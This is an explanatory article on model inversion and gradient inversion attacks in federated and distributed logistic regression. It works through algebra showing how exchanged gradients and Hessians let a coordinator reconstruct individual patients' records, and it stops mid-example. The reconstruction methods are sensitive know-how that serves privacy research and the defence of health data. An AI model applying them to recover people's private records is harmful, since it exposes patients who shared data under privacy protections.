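# Model inversion attacks on iteratively fitted models: how repeated updates leak training data, and why small datasets are most exposed

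## Iterative fitting, what is exchanged, and what an inversion attack is

When a hospital joins a shared logistic regression, its patients' records stay on its own computers. The hospital sends summaries of the records to a central hub, which adds them to the summaries from other hospitals. After a handful of exchanges, all the hospitals have a model fitted to everyone's patients. Eight health systems did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 3,146 patients, to estimate how age, sex, race and ethnicity related to death in hospital. Kim, Neumann and colleagues (2021) report in *Privacy-protecting, reliable response data discovery using COVID-19 patient observations* that in every exchange, each institution computed one vector and one matrix from its own patients and sent them to the hub in a small file. They judged the risk of a privacy breach to be very low.

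In a model inversion attack, someone who holds the summaries, or the model fitted from them, tries to recover values in the original records. The attack's success depends heavily on how many exchanges the attacker sees and how few records each summary is computed from.

A *site* is a party that holds records, such as a hospital or a phone. The *coordinator* collects what the sites send and computes the next version of the model's parameters, called the *iterate*. In one *round*, the coordinator sends out the current iterate and each participating site returns an *update*. Medical researchers have written a good deal about this arrangement. In *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*, Carinci, Fava and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 papers on analysing health data across institutions. The largest group, 37 papers, was on distributed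 regression.

### Fitting a logistic regression in rounds

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of features. Write the features of patient $i$ as a row $x_i$ that begins with a 1 (for the intercept), the outcome as $y_i$, equal to 0 or 1, and the parameters as $\beta$. Stack the rows into a matrix $X$ and the outcomes into a vector $y$. The usual way to find $\beta$ is iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), which the tutorial *Logistic Regression with Iterative (re-)Weighted Least Squares* sets out in full. It starts with every parameter at zero and then repeats one calculation:

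1. Predict each patient's probability, $\mu_i = 1/(1+e^{-x_i^\top \beta})$.
2. Give each patient the weight $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, and put the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $W$. A patient with a fifty-fifty prediction gets the largest possible weight, 1/4. A patient whose outcome looks nearly certain gets a weight near zero.
3. Compute the gradient, $X^\top(y-\mu)$, which adds up the patients' features, each multiplied by the error in that patient's prediction.
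4. Compute the Hessian, $X^\top W X$, a weighted sum of the products of each patient's row with itself.
5. Move to the next iterate, $\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta + (X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top (y-\mu)$.

Step 3 gives the gradient of the log-likelihood, which the fit maximises, while step 4 gives the Hessian of the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood. Rearranging step 5 gives $(X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top W z$, with $z = X\beta + W^{-1}(y-\mu)$. This is a weighted least-squares regression of $z$ on $X$, which gives the method its name. The method is the same as Newton's method, also called Newton-Raphson.

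Ordinary linear regression needs only one such step, because its loss is exactly quadratic and a Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic. The loss in logistic regression is only roughly quadratic. Its weights depend on the probabilities, which depend on $\beta$, so the Hessian changes whenever $\beta$ does. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-pArty Computation Grid LOgistic REgression (SMAC-GLORE)*, say that iteration is needed because no closed-form solution exists.

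As an example, four made-up patients have 0, 1, 2 and 3 risk factors, and the second and fourth died. In the first round, every probability is 0.5, every weight is 0.25, and the gradient is (0, 1), which moves $\beta$ from (0, 0) to (−1.2, 0.8). The gradient would be zero at the solution, but its second entry is still about 0.096 at this new $\beta$, so a second round moves $\beta$ to roughly (−1.36, 0.90). The fit continues until the log-likelihood stops improving or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

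On a single computer, nobody else sees these intermediate quantities. In a distributed fit, the sites send them as messages, and each round produces new sums over the same patients with different weights.

### What crosses the network

Both the gradient and the Hessian are sums over patients, so each site can compute its own part and the coordinator can add the parts together:

$$X^\top W X = \sum_j X_j^\top W_j X_j, \qquad X^\top(y-\mu) = \sum_j X_j^\top (y_j-\mu_j),$$

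where $j$ runs over the sites. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Grid Binary LOgistic REgression (GLORE)*, turned this into a protocol for hospitals in 2012, and the COVID-19 network used it. With $m$ features, each site sends an $(m+1)\times(m+1)$ matrix and a vector of length $m+1$ in every round. The addition loses nothing, and the coefficients matched those of a pooled fit to about fifteen decimal places. Simulated data with 1,000 records took six rounds, a set of 1,253 heart-attack records from Edinburgh took seven, and a set of 141 records with two cancer markers took twelve. Three datasets make no rule, but the smallest did need the most rounds, which is an unfortunate combination for privacy.

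GLORE sites keep sending data after the model is fitted. To test how well the model is calibrated, each site sends the coordinator the predicted probability for every one of its patients. To plot the model's ROC curve (its true-positive rate against its false-positive rate), a site sends enough information for the recipient to work out the patients' outcomes as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the intermediate results of a very small dataset might compromise privacy, and that the calibration test and the curve would increase the risk. *Secure and Efficient Regression Analysis Using a Hybrid Cryptographic Framework* repeats the warning about small datasets and adds that the intermediate results travel in plaintext. *WebGLORE*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, presents a web version of the protocol that sends these results over an encrypted connection to a trusted server. The encryption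 keeps out eavesdroppers, but the server's operator can still read each site's statistics.

NVIDIA's *Federated Logistic Regression with Second-Order Newton-Raphson optimization*, a publicly available example that comes with the company's FLARE toolkit, uses the same exchange. It fits a model to heart-disease records with 13 features from four sites, in five rounds by default. In each round, the code at each site computes exactly the gradient and Hessian above and returns both, along with the number of local training records. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has 105 distinct entries, and the gradient adds 14, which makes 119 numbers a round and 595 over five rounds. The smallest site, in Switzerland, trains on 30 patients, whose features and outcomes come to 420 values. The site therefore returns more numbers than its training data contains. This does not prove that a recipient could solve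 for the 420 values, since many of the 595 numbers may be partly redundant.

Neural networks have too many parameters for sites to send a Hessian, so the sites return only gradients or parameters. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for training on data that stays on people's phones, and compared two ways of doing it.

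In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the coordinator picks some of the sites, and site $k$ returns $g_k$, the average gradient of the loss over its $n_k$ records at the current iterate $w_t$. When all sites take part, the coordinator then makes the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n$ the number of records at all sites together.

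In FedAvg (federated averaging), a site takes many gradient steps before it returns anything. It splits its $n_k$ records into batches of size $B$, takes a step on each batch, and goes through its data $E$ times, which makes $E n_k/B$ steps per round. It then returns its final parameters, and the coordinator averages them with those from the other sites. With 600 images of handwritten digits at each site, batches of 10 and five passes, each site took 300 steps per round, and the shared network reached 99 percent accuracy in 20 rounds, compared with 626 for FedSGD. An attacker on FedAvg therefore sees fewer updates, and each one combines many gradients. But if a site makes one pass with all its records in one batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD. The site returns $w_t - \eta g_k$, and anyone who knows $w_t$ and $\eta$ can recover the gradient $g_k$ by subtracting and dividing.

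McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it still allows an update to contain as much information as the data. The second is an expectation, and whether it holds depends on the model and the number of records. Their larger digit network, for example, has 1,663,370 parameters, while 600 images of 28 by 28 pixels contain 470,400 values.

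### Three meanings of "dataset size"

When small datasets are said to be at risk, "small" can refer to the size of any of three sets of records. The *local dataset* is the records at one site, and the *pooled dataset* is the records at all sites. The *batch* is the records used in one gradient calculation. If the site sends each gradient immediately, each update is based on one batch.

| Example | Local dataset | Pooled dataset | Batch | Distinct numbers in one update |
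|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, cancer markers | 70 or 71 | 141 | whole local dataset | 9 |
| NVIDIA, Swiss site | 30 | 486 | whole local dataset | 119 |
| McMahan and colleagues, digits, FedAvg | 600 | 60,000 | 10 | 1,663,370 |
| McMahan and colleagues, colour photographs, FedAvg | 500 | 50,000 | 50 | about 1,000,000 |

A large pool does not protect a site's data from a coordinator that receives each site's update separately. The Swiss site's sums cover 30 patients whether the pool holds 486 people or half a million. Batch size matters most in experiments on neural networks, where a researcher may reconstruct one image from the gradient of that image alone and then describe the dataset as containing tens of thousands of images.

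### Who can see what

The coordinator sees the most, because it receives every site's update in every round and sent out the iterate at which each update was computed. An *honest-but-curious* coordinator follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives, whereas a *malicious* one changes what it sends so that the replies reveal more. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks of both kinds. The malicious attacks include sending different models to different sites and inserting extra components into the network that separate one record's contribution from the rest.

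Another site usually sees only the iterates from the rounds it takes part in, which is less than the coordinator sees, but some protocols reveal more. In GLORE's peer-to-peer variant, every site receives every other site's update, so each sees as much as the coordinator would. In the COVID-19 network, the hub returned the combined matrix as well as the coefficients. If only two sites took part in such a scheme, either could subtract its own contribution to recover the other's. Subtraction with eight sites leaves the sum over the other seven, which is much less useful unless several of them collude.

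A recipient of the final model sees none of the rounds. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a systematic treatment of privacy attacks on machine learning, distinguishes *white-box* access, where the attacker has the model's parameters, from *black-box* access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the predictions. Analysts fall somewhere in between. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that they may get whole sequences of iterates from several training runs with different settings.

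Secure aggregation hides each site's update from the coordinator but reveals the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), by Bonawitz and colleagues, introduced an efficient version for federated learning. Each pair of sites agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If hospital A's true value is 5, hospital B's is 8 and their shared number is 17, A sends 22 and B sends −9. The coordinator learns the total, 13, but neither true value. Real protocols do this for every entry of the update and every pair of sites, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large number so that a masked value looks completely random. Because the coordinator still learns the sum, the protection depends on how many records contribute to it, and a malicious coordinator can sometimes arrange for one record to dominate. For logistic regression,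 Shi, Jiang and colleagues kept the sums hidden too, inside an encrypted computation that releases only the final coefficients. Differential privacy instead adds random noise, so that no single record can change the probability of any output by much.

### Model inversion and its neighbours

The term "model inversion" first referred to an attack on a finished model. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a linear regression that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's background and genes. The attacker has the model, a patient's actual stable dose, some facts such as age, race, height and weight, and published figures on how common each genetic variant is. The attacker fills in the patient's record with each possible variant in turn, runs the model and compares the predicted dose with the actual one. The attacker then weights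 each variant by how closely the doses match and by how common the variant is, and picks the one with the highest weight. These guesses were right up to 58 percent of the time, against 36 percent without the model.

The attack was only about 4 percent more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. That gap measures how much the model leaked about the study's participants in particular. The rest of the attack's accuracy comes from a real connection between genes and dose, which any accurate model has to capture and which exposes people who never took part just as much.

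A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to faces in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. Given a person's name and a face-recognition model that reports its confidence, their program adjusts the pixels of an image to make the model's confidence in that name as high as possible. With the simplest of three models, skilled workers who saw the resulting image picked the right person out of a line-up close to 95 percent of the time. Because the program searches for an image that the model strongly associates with the name, the result need not match any photograph in the training set.

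In the wider sense, used in the rest of this discussion, an inversion attack is any attempt to infer values in the records from what a fit releases, including intermediate updates. Recovering a record fully or approximately is called *reconstruction*. Three related terms are easily confused with it.

*Gradient inversion* uses a participant's model updates, either gradients or parameter changes, to reconstruct their local training data (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025). McMahan and colleagues describe the simplest case in a footnote. If a phone's model takes as input a list of which words its owner has typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words those were. Against neural networks, attackers either search for data whose gradient matches the one they received or solve for the data layer by layer.

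In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out only whether it was in the training data. Even this can do harm. If a hospital trained its model on people with an infectious disease, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour was infected.

*Attribute inference* uses a model to infer one unknown detail about a person from details already known. For example, someone who knows a heart patient's age, sex and blood pressure could use the model to infer whether the patient's fasting blood sugar was high. The warfarin attack, the original "model inversion", was of this type.

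*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) treats these goals as versions of a single game. The attacker knows every training record but one, and possibly part of that one, and must choose among $M$ candidates for what is missing. The game becomes attribute inference when only one attribute is unknown, and a form of membership inference when $M=2$.

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline, whatever the attacker's goal. If 90 percent of patients share an attribute, an attacker can be right 90 percent of the time by always guessing it, and will have learned nothing. Salem and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the attacker's *advantage*, $(p-G)/(1-G)$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the rate achievable from prior knowledge alone. An attack that is right 92 percent of the time on that attribute has an advantage of 0.2.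 The warfarin attack, with a success rate of 58 percent against a baseline of 36 percent, has an advantage of about 0.34. Averages can also hide the greater risk to people with unusual records, which are often much easier to pick out than typical ones.

### Kinds of evidence

Algebra can sometimes show whether a given set of updates determines the training records, and any such result holds for every dataset that meets the stated conditions. General theorems put an upper bound on what any attacker could learn, given the number of rounds and records. These bounds cover even attacks not yet invented, but for realistic models they are often too loose to be useful, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* acknowledges.

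A successful laboratory attack proves that the danger exists for the particular data tested. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, since a better one may succeed, and researchers have only begun to work out when a failure rules out stronger attacks. Laboratory results also apply to a real hospital only as far as the test data resemble the hospital's own. Audits of working software, including GLORE's successors, address the more practical question of what information the programs that hospitals install send, to whom, and how many patients' data it is based on.

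## Algebra: what one exchanged update reveals

Suppose a site has one patient, a 70-year-old who died, and is helping to fit a logistic regression with an intercept and age. With both parameters at zero, the model predicts a 50 percent chance of death. The prediction is off by 0.5, so the site returns the gradient (0.5, 35). Anyone who receives it can divide the second number by the first to get the patient's age, 70. The signs show the outcome, since a survivor's gradient would have been (−0.5, −35).

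The division works at any iterate and with any number of features. One record with features $x$ contributes $y-\mu$ to the intercept's entry of the gradient and $(y-\mu)x$ to the other entries, so the prediction error cancels. The same thing happens inside a neural network. A unit in a fully connected layer computes $z = w^\top x + b$, and if $L$ is the loss on one record, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

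whenever the denominator is not zero. The attacker does not need to know the loss function or the outcome.

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server in this way. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the result to deeper networks. If a layer with an intercept has only fully connected layers before it, and the loss changes with at least one output of each of those layers, the gradients from a single input uniquely determine that input. In an image classifier that ends with a fully connected layer, the division gives only the features that earlier layers extracted from the photograph.

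Leaving out the intercept offers little protection, because the gradient is still a multiple of the record. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) shows how to find the multiple by working backwards from the next layer. Convolutional layers are harder to invert. They apply the same weights at many places in an image, so each weight's gradient is already a sum over those places.

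A lone record can also be recovered after several local training steps. Each step changes the first layer's weights by $x$ times some number and the intercept by that same number, so dividing the total weight change by the total intercept change still gives $x$, as Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) point out in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) applies the same division to the difference between two gradients of a logistic regression to compute a record exactly.

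### Several records in one gradient

With a batch of records, the same division gives a mixture. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, write it as

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b} = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\partial L_j/\partial b}{\sum_k \partial L_k/\partial b},$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on record $j$ and $L$ is the average over the batch. *ARES* (2026) calls this a weighted average of the inputs. The weights do add up to 1, but some can be negative, which makes it an odd sort of average.

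Suppose there are three patients aged 40, 50 and 70, and only the oldest died. With the parameters at zero, the two survivors each have an error of −0.5 and the patient who died has an error of 0.5. The gradient is (−0.5, −10), and the ratio of its second entry to its first is 20. This ratio is an "average age" with weights 1, 1 and −1, or 40 + 50 − 70. If the numbers of deaths and survivors were equal, the first entry would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

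Mixing therefore hides the records here and misleads the attacker, who has no obvious way to know that nobody in the data is 20. Diana and colleagues stress this problem for tabular data. A made-up patient aged 20 looks like any other row in a table, whereas a person can often see that a reconstructed photograph is a jumble.

How well a batch hides a record depends on the weights as well as the number of records. Suppose that at a later iterate the model predicts the two survivors' outcomes well, with errors of −0.02 each, but badly underestimates the 70-year-old's risk, with an error of 0.9. The ratio is now about 71.2, only 1.2 years from the true age. *Fidel* (2021) describes the same effect in neural networks, where one image's contribution to a unit can be so much larger than the others' that the image is clearly visible. A patient whose outcome the model predicts badly is thus easier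 to expose than one would expect from the batch size.

### When only one record activates a unit

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $z$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. When $z$ is negative, small changes to the unit's weights do not change its output, so the record contributes nothing to that unit's gradient.

Suppose a unit computes age minus 60. Only the 70-year-old of the three patients above activates it, so the other two have weights $\alpha_j$ of zero and contribute nothing to the unit's gradient, and the ratio is exactly 70. A unit that computes age minus 45 would mix data from the patients aged 50 and 70. A layer with a thousand units gives the attacker a thousand ratios, and some may isolate a record by chance.

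Boenisch and colleagues measured how often that happens in networks with random weights. With 1,000 units and batches of 100, an honest-but-curious coordinator could perfectly recover about 22 percent of ImageNet photographs but only about 6 percent of handwritten digits. For film reviews, the figure fell from 90 percent in batches of 20 to 13 percent in batches of 200. *Fidel* notes that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, makes isolation more likely. A malicious coordinator can also choose weights to isolate records.

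Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, give a sufficient condition for recovering a whole batch from a fully connected network. If every record has at least two units in the last ReLU layer that only it activates, and at least one in each earlier ReLU layer, their algorithm recovers the labels exactly and the inputs to within a bounded error.

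Pan and colleagues also proved that a gradient does not always identify its batch. Infinitely many batches produce the same gradient if three conditions hold: no record has a first-layer unit to itself, the batch has more records than the first layer has units, and the layer has fewer units than the input has features. This is because one can alter the records without changing the first layer's outputs, and choose the alterations so that their effects on the summed gradient cancel. For eight medical images and a first layer of seven units, they built a batch of mostly unrecognisable images whose gradient matched the original to within about $10^{-8}$. However, they found that ordinary batches rarely activate the first layer uniformly enough to meet the first condition, and proposed removing the first ReLU layer to guarantee that no record has a unit to itself.

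Isolation is sufficient for a leak but not necessary. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) shows that a single gradient can identify the records in a batch for a broad class of networks, including ones with smooth activation functions that never switch a record off completely. The proof assumes that the records are linearly independent, so the batch cannot have more records than features. Batches of images with thousands of pixels easily stay within that limit, but a health dataset with 13 features would do so only in batches of 13 or fewer.

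### The first round of IRLS

*FedNew* (2022) warns that sending a Hessian along with the gradient, as sites do in IRLS, makes the data more vulnerable because it reveals more about them. A very small example shows how much more.

A site has two patients, aged 40 and 70, and the older one died. With the parameters at zero, every weight is 1/4, so four times the Hessian is

$$4X^\top W X = X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 110 \\ 110 & 6{,}500 \end{pmatrix}.$$

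These entries are the number of patients, the sum of their ages and the sum of the squared ages. The two ages sum to 110 and their squares sum to 6,500, so their product is $(110^2 - 6{,}500)/2 = 2{,}800$. They are therefore the solutions of $t^2 - 110t + 2{,}800 = 0$, which are 40 and 70. The gradient is (0, 15). Its first entry is zero only if exactly one of the two patients died. Its second entry, half the difference between the ages, is positive only if the older one died, so the coordinator now has both complete records.

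Adding more features would not protect these patients. The coordinator could find the two values of each feature in the same way, then use the Hessian's cross-products to tell which values belong to the same person.

For the three patients aged 40, 50 and 70, one of whom died, the gradient is still (−0.5, −10). Its second entry gives only the dead patient's age minus half the sum of all three ages. The Hessian supplies that sum, 160, so the dead patient's age is −10 + 80 = 70. (A coordinator without the Hessian might get the sum from a published table that lists the number of patients and their mean age.) The other two ages add up to 90. The Hessian also gives the sum of the squared ages, 9,000, and subtracting $70^2$ leaves 4,100. The only two numbers that fit are 40 and 50.

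The step that exposed the 70-year-old works at a site of any size. With $g$ for the gradient and $h$ for the first column of the Hessian, both at zero,

$$X^\top y = g + 2h.$$

The left-hand side is the number of cases (patients with the outcome), followed by the sum of each feature over the cases. If there is one case, those sums are that person's record. If a hospital sent totals over 10,000 patients and only one had died, the first round would still reveal that patient's age, blood pressure and every other feature in the model. A lone survivor would be just as exposed. With two cases, the coordinator gets the sum of two records, but a yes-or-no feature that adds to 0 or 2 still reveals both people's values. A rule that a site must have a minimum number of patients, such as 50, would miss much of the risk unless it also set a minimum number of cases and of non-cases.

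Shi and colleagues replace the changing Hessian with $X^\top X/4$ in every round. Without their encryption, the coordinator would therefore receive the same sums as in these examples every round.

For most groups of four or more, algebra alone can no longer recover every record from the first round. If three survivors' ages add up to 160 and their squares to 9,000, infinitely many combinations of real numbers fit. But if the site records ages in whole years, only 40, 50 and 70 fit. Knowing which values a feature can take gives the attacker extra equations. Yes-or-no features are the extreme case because they have only two possible values.

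### Records made of zeros and ones

*Quantification of the Leakage in Federated Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies data in which every feature is 0 or 1, as is common in genetics. Two parties train a logistic regression with secure aggregation, but because there are only two, either can recover the other's gradient by subtracting their own from the aggregate.

The parties replace the logistic loss with a quadratic approximation that is easier to encrypt. With outcomes $Y$ coded as −1 and 1, the gradient becomes

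$$\tfrac14 X^\top X\,\beta - \tfrac12 X^\top Y.$$

An attacker cannot recover $X^\top X$ from one gradient and, by Li and colleagues' count, needs about as many gradients as there are features, all from the same records at different iterates. But a site that uses ordinary IRLS starting from zero reveals the matrix in its first update, because the Hessian at zero is $X^\top X/4$.

For zeros and ones, $X^\top X$ is a table of counts. Its diagonal gives the number of records with each feature, and the other entries give the number with each pair of features. If two of three patients smoke, one has diabetes and one has both, then one patient has both, one only smokes and one has neither. For larger tables, Li and colleagues had a computer search for zeros and ones that match all the counts. These are the times in seconds:

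| Records in batch | 5 features | 10 features | 15 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 9 | several batches fit | 17.7 | 74.5 | 89.9 |
| 11 | several batches fit | 39.3 | 665.6 | 1,634.8 |

Larger batches protected the records in two ways. With five features, more than one possible batch matched the counts at batch sizes of 9 and 11 records, so the attacker could not tell which was real. With more features, only one batch matched, and increasing the batch size just slowed the search. This slowdown is weak protection, because an attacker could still recover someone's genetic data in 27 minutes on a desktop processor.

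The table does not show which sizes are safe and which are not. Li and colleagues report one time for each combination and do not say how many batches they tried, and ambiguity can start earlier. Suppose that four patients all have the same outcome, and consider three medical conditions. In one batch, the first patient has all three conditions and the others have one each, all different. In another, three patients have two conditions each, in the three possible pairs, and the fourth has none. In both batches, each condition occurs in two patients and each pair of conditions in one, so $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$ are the same. Under the quadratic loss, the gradient depends on the records only through these two products, so both batches give the same gradients and more rounds would not separate them.

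Adding more parties has the same effect as enlarging the batch. The attacker may still recover the other parties' records but cannot tell which party each one came from. Li and colleagues were less successful when a party took steps on several batches before sending an update. They proved that infinitely many sets of symmetric matrices then fit the update. But their proof does not require those matrices to come from zeros and ones, so it leaves open whether only a few sets of real records would fit.

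### What these calculations assume

All of these results assume that the attacker knows the model and the exact values in the update. Pan and colleagues, for example, give their attacker the true average gradient, the network's architecture and all its parameters. An honest-but-curious coordinator normally has this information. The values exchanged in regression protocols are also nearly exact; otherwise, Wu and colleagues could not have matched a pooled fit so closely.

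Noise affects some of the calculations much more than others. If the sum of squares in the two-patient example were 1 percent too high, the coordinator would get ages of about 39 and 71, so the noise would hardly protect the patients. In the first round of the single-patient example, an error of 0.01 in the intercept's entry changes the estimated age from 70 to about 69. But once the model predicts a 99 percent chance of death for that patient, the gradient is only (0.01, 0.7), and the same error changes the estimate to 35.

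We cannot work out from algebra how often a site has a single case, or how often a unit isolates a record. The first depends on how rare the outcome is and whether the software blocks sums over very few cases. The second depends on the network's weights and the data, which is why Boenisch and colleagues got such different figures for digits and photographs with the same number of units and batch size.

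## Algebra: what several rounds reveal together

Suppose the four made-up patients from the first example had blood-test results of 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of risk factors. As before, the second and fourth died. From the first round, the coordinator can work out that there are four patients, that the results of the two who died add up to 4, that the survivors' results add up to 2, and that the four squares add up to 14. If we write the results of those who died as $2+s$ and $2-s$ and the survivors' as $1+t$ and $1-t$, the condition on the squares becomes $s^2+t^2=2$. The true values are $s=t=1$, but every other point on that circle also fits. For example, the first update would have been the same if the patients who died had results of about 0.59 and 3.41 and both survivors had results of exactly 1.

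The second round settles the matter. The iterate is now (−1.2, 0.8), so the patients with results of 0 and 3 have weights of 0.178 and the other two have weights of 0.240. The first entry of the new Hessian is the sum of these weights, 0.836. The alternative patients would have given 0.846, and no other point on the circle gives 0.836 except those that swap two patients with the same outcome. (If the test only gave whole numbers, the coordinator would not have needed the second round, because no other whole numbers fit.)

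The extra information comes from the weights. Each time the iterate changes, IRLS gives the patients new weights, so the coordinator sees a differently weighted sum of the same patients' data. Protocols with a constant Hessian, such as the one by Shi and colleagues, avoid this because only the gradient adds new information after the first round. *Achieving Both Valid and Secure Logistic Regression Analysis on Aggregated Data* (2011) also proposes a constant Hessian, mainly to avoid repeated matrix inversions.

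Changing weights can even distinguish datasets that a quadratic loss cannot. Under the quadratic loss that Li and colleagues studied, two different batches of four patients with three medical conditions gave identical gradients in every round. Ordinary IRLS distinguishes them. When the intercept is 0 and the coefficient for each condition is 1, the weights add up to 0.635 in one batch and 0.565 in the other.

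### Counting equations

With $p$ parameters, including the intercept, each round of IRLS gives the coordinator $p$ numbers in the gradient and $p(p+1)/2$ distinct numbers in the Hessian. A site with $n$ patients has about $np$ unknown values, since each patient has $p-1$ features and an outcome. Each round therefore supplies enough numbers for at most $(p+3)/2$ patients.

| Fit | Parameters | Rounds | Numbers received | Enough for at most | Patients at the site |
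|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up hospital | 10 | 6 | 390 | 39 | 400 |
| Wu and colleagues, cancer markers | 3 | 12 | 108 | 36 | 70 or 71 |
| NVIDIA, Swiss site | 14 | 5 | 595 | 42 | 30 |

The made-up hospital has about 4,000 unknown values and sends 390 numbers. If its features can take any value, infinitely many datasets fit those numbers, and no attack can pick out the real one from the updates alone. But an attack could still recover individual records. If the hospital had a single death, for example, the first round would reveal that patient's record.

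The Swiss site has at least as many equations as unknowns, but that alone does not expose its records, because some equations repeat others. For a yes-or-no feature, $x^2=x$, so the feature's diagonal entry in the Hessian equals its entry in the intercept's column. With nine such features, a ten-parameter model gives 56 different numbers per round instead of 65. But each unknown is then only a 0 or a 1, so far fewer equations may be enough to recover the records.

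Late rounds also add little. In the blood-test example, the slope goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.904 and 0.908, and the weights add up to 1, 0.836, 0.801 and 0.800. The last two Hessians are nearly the same, so their equations are too. Newton's method converges so quickly that a fit of six rounds may contain only three or four that differ enough to be useful.

The count falls further when sites reveal less per round. With a constant $X^\top X$, the six rounds of the ten-parameter fit would give 55 numbers once and 10 in each round, 115 in all, or enough for 11 patients. A site that returns only gradients gives $p$ numbers a round, enough for one patient. But such limited disclosure is uncommon in regression. According to *PrivLogit* (2016), nearly all existing protocols for privacy-preserving logistic regression use Newton's method.

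The count comes out very differently when the parties hold different features of the same people. Gonçalves, Bessa and Pinson (2020), in *A critical overview of privacy-preserving approaches for collaborative forecasting*, studied energy companies that forecast their output together, each using its own past output as features. In every round, a company multiplies its data by its current coefficients and sends the result to a central node. With $T$ records, $n$ companies and $p$ features per company, the node has received $Tnk$ numbers from a company after $k$ rounds. It does not know the $Tp$ values in the company's data or the $pnk$ coefficients. The numbers catch up with the unknowns when

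$$k = \left\lceil \frac{Tp}{Tn-pn} \right\rceil .$$

The companies also receive combined results from the node, and a similar formula gives the number of rounds one company needs to work out its competitors' data. For one of the paper's simulated cases, with ten companies, three past values each and 20,000 records, the formula gives five rounds, while the fit took about 50 to converge.

More records speed up this attack, because each record adds numbers to every message. But in a hospital network like GLORE, message length depends only on the number of parameters, so extra patients add unknowns without adding equations. Small datasets are therefore most exposed when the parties hold records of different people, but not necessarily when they hold different facts about the same people.

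The count by Gonçalves and colleagues does not prove their conclusion that the node can recover the data after that many rounds. The node sees only products $ZB$ of data $Z$ and coefficients $B$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the data $ZM$ with coefficients $M^{-1}B$ give the same products. An attacker needs other facts to rule out these alternatives, for example that the columns of $Z$ are the same time series shifted by different amounts. Their argument that adding noise to the coefficients would not protect the data is more convincing. The attacker can solve for the noisy coefficients instead of the true ones, so the number of unknowns stays the same.

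### When two Hessians are enough

For very small sites, algebra gives a definite answer. Suppose a site has no more patients than the model has parameters, and that no patient's row is a weighted sum of the others' rows. The coordinator receives two Hessians,

$$H_1 = X^\top W_1 X, \qquad H_2 = X^\top W_2 X,$$

and computes $H_1H_2^{\dagger}$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices without one. Because the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, $XX^\dagger$ is the identity matrix, and the product simplifies to

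$$H_1H_2^{\dagger} = X^\top\, W_1W_2^{-1}\, (X^\top)^{\dagger}.$$

Multiplying this by patient $i$'s record $x_i$ gives

$$H_1H_2^{\dagger}\,x_i = \frac{w_{i1}}{w_{i2}}\,x_i ,$$

where $w_{i1}$ and $w_{i2}$ are the patient's weights in the two rounds. Each record is therefore an eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the stretching factor is the ratio of the patient's two weights. Any standard numerical program can find eigenvectors. They come out with arbitrary lengths, but every record starts with a 1 for the intercept, so dividing each vector by its first entry gives the patient's actual values. The coordinator can then compute every predicted probability and solve the gradient equation for the outcomes.

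A small case shows the calculation. Two patients have test results of 1 and 3. Both weights are 0.25 in the first round, and in a later round they are 0.24 and 0.16. The coordinator receives

$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 1.68 \end{pmatrix}.$$

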